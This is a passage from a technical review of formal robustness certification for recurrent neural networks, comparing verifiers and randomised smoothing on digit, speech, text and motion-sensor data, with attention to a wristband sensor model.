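The table gives typical results. In every row but the last, the networks classify handwritten digits. Most of these rows use images cut into slices, and one uses pen strokes. The times were measured on different computers.

| Verifier | Network | Steps | Budget | Certified | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | LSTM | 14 | Largest provable budget | Budgets instead of shares | 86 s on 16 processors |
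| Ryou and colleagues | LSTM, 2 layers of 32 units | 4 | 0.01 | 92% | 29 s |
| Ryou and colleagues | LSTM, 1 layer of 32 | 7 | 0.01 | 63% | 32 s |
| Lin and colleagues, one plane | LSTM, 1 layer of 32 | 7 | 0.012 | 53% | 3 s |
| Lin and colleagues, 16 parts | LSTM, 1 layer of 32 | 7 | 0.011 | 71% | 45 s |
| Lin and colleagues, 16 parts | LSTM, 1 layer of 32 | 7 | 0.02 | 3% | 45 s |
| Lin and Hong | LSTM, 32 units | 7 | First budget at which the basic method fails | 8 of 50 recovered | Longer than the basic method |
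| Lin and Hong | Plain tanh network, 16 units | 45 | As above | 16 of 50 recovered | Longer than the basic method |
| Xie and Alanwar | Simplified GRU, 2 layers of 64 | Unlimited repeats of a text | Any synonyms | 72% | Under 1 s |

Sequence length affects certification more than network size does. PROVER certified 91% of images for a one-layer LSTM with 32 units and four steps, and 95% for one with 128 units. With seven steps instead of four, the share fell from 91% to 63%. Ko and colleagues needed four hours for 1,000 images with four steps and a day with 14, so the time grew faster than the number of steps.

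The certified budgets were also smaller for early steps than for late ones, because the error in an early bound passes through all the later steps. The network may actually be less sensitive to changes at early steps, since an LSTM that forgets is least affected by its earliest readings.

Comparisons between verifiers are most reliable when they use the same trained network. On one seven-step LSTM at a budget of 0.012, DeepPrism with a single pair of planes certified 53% of the images, while PROVER's basic version certified 14% in about the same time. The difference was small when both systems used several planes. Ryou and colleagues also compared PROVER with POPQORN on ten randomly chosen images, using an LSTM they trained themselves. For changes to the first slice of an image, PROVER's basic version took 65 seconds, its full version 348 and POPQORN 2,160. Both PROVER versions also certified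 larger budgets than POPQORN.

The 16 recoveries in the pen-stroke row are harder to interpret. Lin and Hong raised the budget by 0.001 at a time until the basic method failed, then tried their own method at that budget. A recovery may therefore mean an improvement of only 0.001. Their budgets also limit the $L_2$ norm of the change at each step, so they aren't comparable to the $L_\infty$ budgets in the other rows. Recoveries became rarer with longer sequences and wider networks. At 45 steps and 128 units, the tanh network had one recovery among 50.

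PROVER is the only one of these systems whose developers tested it on motion data. Their LSTM had four layers of 256 units, much larger than the digit networks, and recognised six activities from accelerations and rotation speeds with 88% accuracy. Ryou and colleagues tested 100 correctly classified recordings and report that the full version certified more of them than the basic version at every budget, but they show the percentages only in a plot. Developers tested the later systems on images, pen strokes, speech or text.

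The LSTM in that test also took fewer steps than our wristband network. It read recordings of up to six seconds, at 50 readings per second, in half-second pieces. If the pieces did not overlap, it covered 300 readings in 12 steps. A network that reads the wristband's 128 readings one by one takes more than ten times as many steps, and each step adds gate products and error. Reading the signal in larger pieces might therefore be the easiest way to make it possible to prove a sensor model robust.

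### Sequences without a fixed length

All the verifiers that unroll a network need to know the length of the sequence. Xie and Alanwar avoid this for networks in which each state entry follows its own simple rule:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \leq a_t < 1$$

Both $a_t$ and $u_t$ depend on the input but not on the previous state. Mamba has this form, and so does minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gates read only the input. The recurrence doesn't rotate the state, so it adds no error beyond what is already in the intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$. If these intervals stay within fixed limits, the interval for the state settles, and one calculation can cover any number of steps.

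In Xie and Alanwar's main test, a film review follows any number of copies of a neutral text, and the attacker may replace words with synonyms throughout. No ordinarily trained network had a provably safe prediction for any review under these substitutions. Xie and Alanwar then included the interval bounds in the training loss to train networks whose predictions could be proved safe. A small minGRU-type model trained this way reached 83.7% accuracy on unaltered reviews, and its predictions were provably safe for 72.2% of reviews, whatever the number of copies. The ordinarily trained networks were modestly more accurate, at 85.8% to 90.8%.

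Part of this robustness comes from the model forgetting earlier text. Xie and Alanwar limited how long the model could remember, and when 4,096 words of neutral text followed a review, they could find no trace of the review in the output. The guarantee also covers only repetitions of one known text, and they could certify nothing when they allowed words from a set of eight to appear in any order.

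Their experiments also show a weakness of training on short inputs. A state entry that changes very slowly barely reacts within a training text, so it has little effect on the training loss, but a perturbation can build up in it over a much longer text. In an earlier round of training, Mamba and minGRU-type models lost their certificates for unlimited contexts, mostly for this reason. A sensor model trained on short windows and then run continuously could have the same problem.

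None of these unlimited certificates apply to LSTMs or ordinary GRUs, whose gates depend on the previous hidden state. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units in which the effect of every perturbation fades, but the interval bounds eventually grow to a width of at least 0.94, however small the budget. The hidden state can only range from −1 to 1, so such a bound is nearly useless. Linear bounds work better but are slow to compute. With them, the certified budget for a word 64 positions back was still at least a tenth of that for the last word, but each bound took almost three minutes.

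### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing does not look inside the network, so it works for any architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the series many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the attacker changes the series slightly, the clouds of noisy copies before and after the change largely overlap, so a clear majority cannot disappear. For two labels, *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) gives the standard formula for the certified $L_2$ radius:

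$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $p$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.4$, the radius is 0.51 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.93 for $p = 0.99$.

Dong and colleagues tested smoothing on LSTM-FCN, which combines an LSTM with convolutional layers. One dataset, CricketX, contains motion recordings with 300 readings and 12 labels. They used 1,000 noisy copies per series and a related formula for several labels. The last column shows the $L_\infty$ budget that fits within the average radius, which is the radius divided by $\sqrt{300}$:

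| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Equivalent $L_\infty$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.8% | 0.237 | 0.014 |
| 0.4 | 72.6% | 0.798 | 0.046 |
| 0.8 | 68.5% | 1.360 | 0.079 |
| 1.6 | 65.6% | 1.722 | 0.099 |

These are the largest budgets so far for sequences of this length, and they lower accuracy by only about seven points. But the averages don't show how many series were both correctly labelled and safe. At $\sigma = 0.1$, even nearly perfect classifiers in the study had an average radius of only 0.248. If the study had assigned a radius of zero to the 27% of CricketX series that the network misclassified, the average could not have reached 0.237, so the study apparently either includes the radii of those series in the average or excludes the series altogether.

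A large radius can also mean that the classifier no longer uses the signal. On ChlorineConcentration, a sensor dataset with three labels, the hybrid's average radius reached 3.3 at the strongest noise, but its accuracy fell to 54.3%. The convolutional and attention-based networks had accuracies within one percentage point of that. All of them had probably begun to give most series the same label, which makes a classifier very robust but not very useful.

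Dong and colleagues tried to improve the certificates by blanking out parts of the series and averaging the results. This often helped two of the architectures but made the third, the LSTM hybrid, less accurate on CricketX. They suggest that one missing value can affect how a recurrent network processes every later value. Training five separate networks and averaging their outputs worked better but took five times as long.

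Smoothing certifies the vote among noisy copies, not the original network, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the vote is only a sample. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes slow prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. A wristband would have to classify 1,000 copies of every window, which is unrealistic for a small chip that can barely keep up with one.

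### Between the proofs and the attacks

Results on handwritten digits allow a rough comparison between the perturbation budgets that can be proved safe and those known to do harm. In the digit test by Deka and colleagues, a change of 0.05 per pixel cut a plain tanh network's accuracy by 35 percentage points. The best seven-step result in the table above proves safety for only 3% of images at 0.02. If both tests used the same pixel scale, most images have neither a proof of safety nor a known attack across a wide range of budgets.

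The gap is larger for speech. Ryou and colleagues used the basic version of PROVER to certify 70% of spoken-digit recordings against noise 80 decibels below the speech, or a ten-thousandth of its amplitude. DeepPrism certified 85% and took almost five minutes per recording. Coda and colleagues attacked speech with a universal perturbation that had a tenth of its power, or about a third of its amplitude. The two studies measure loudness differently, but the attack's amplitude was thousands of times that of the certified noise.

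Some inputs in this gap are safe, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. At a budget of 0.013, PROVER's basic version certified 39% of images for one LSTM and the full version certified 89%, so at least half of the images were safe but the basic version could not prove it. For a similar LSTM at a budget of 0.02, DeepPrism certified 20% of images when it used four triangular parts and 64% when it used 16 rectangular ones. Other inputs in the gap are vulnerable to small changes that the attacks missed, as happened with the engine speed messages and the bone outlines.

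For motion sensors, the attacks on recurrent networks used budgets of 0.15 to 0.3, in each study's own units. The smoothed LSTM hybrid's guarantee comes closest to these budgets, at the equivalent of 0.099 per reading. An attack that changes all 300 readings by 0.3 has an $L_2$ norm of 5.2, three times the largest average radius on CricketX. Many of the attack budgets are so large that the correct label might change, in which case a useful classifier's prediction should not be provably constant over the whole range.

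A certificate also covers only the kind of change it describes. A proof for small changes to each value does not cover Tamura and colleagues' timing attack on handwriting or the replay of a genuine recording of another movement.
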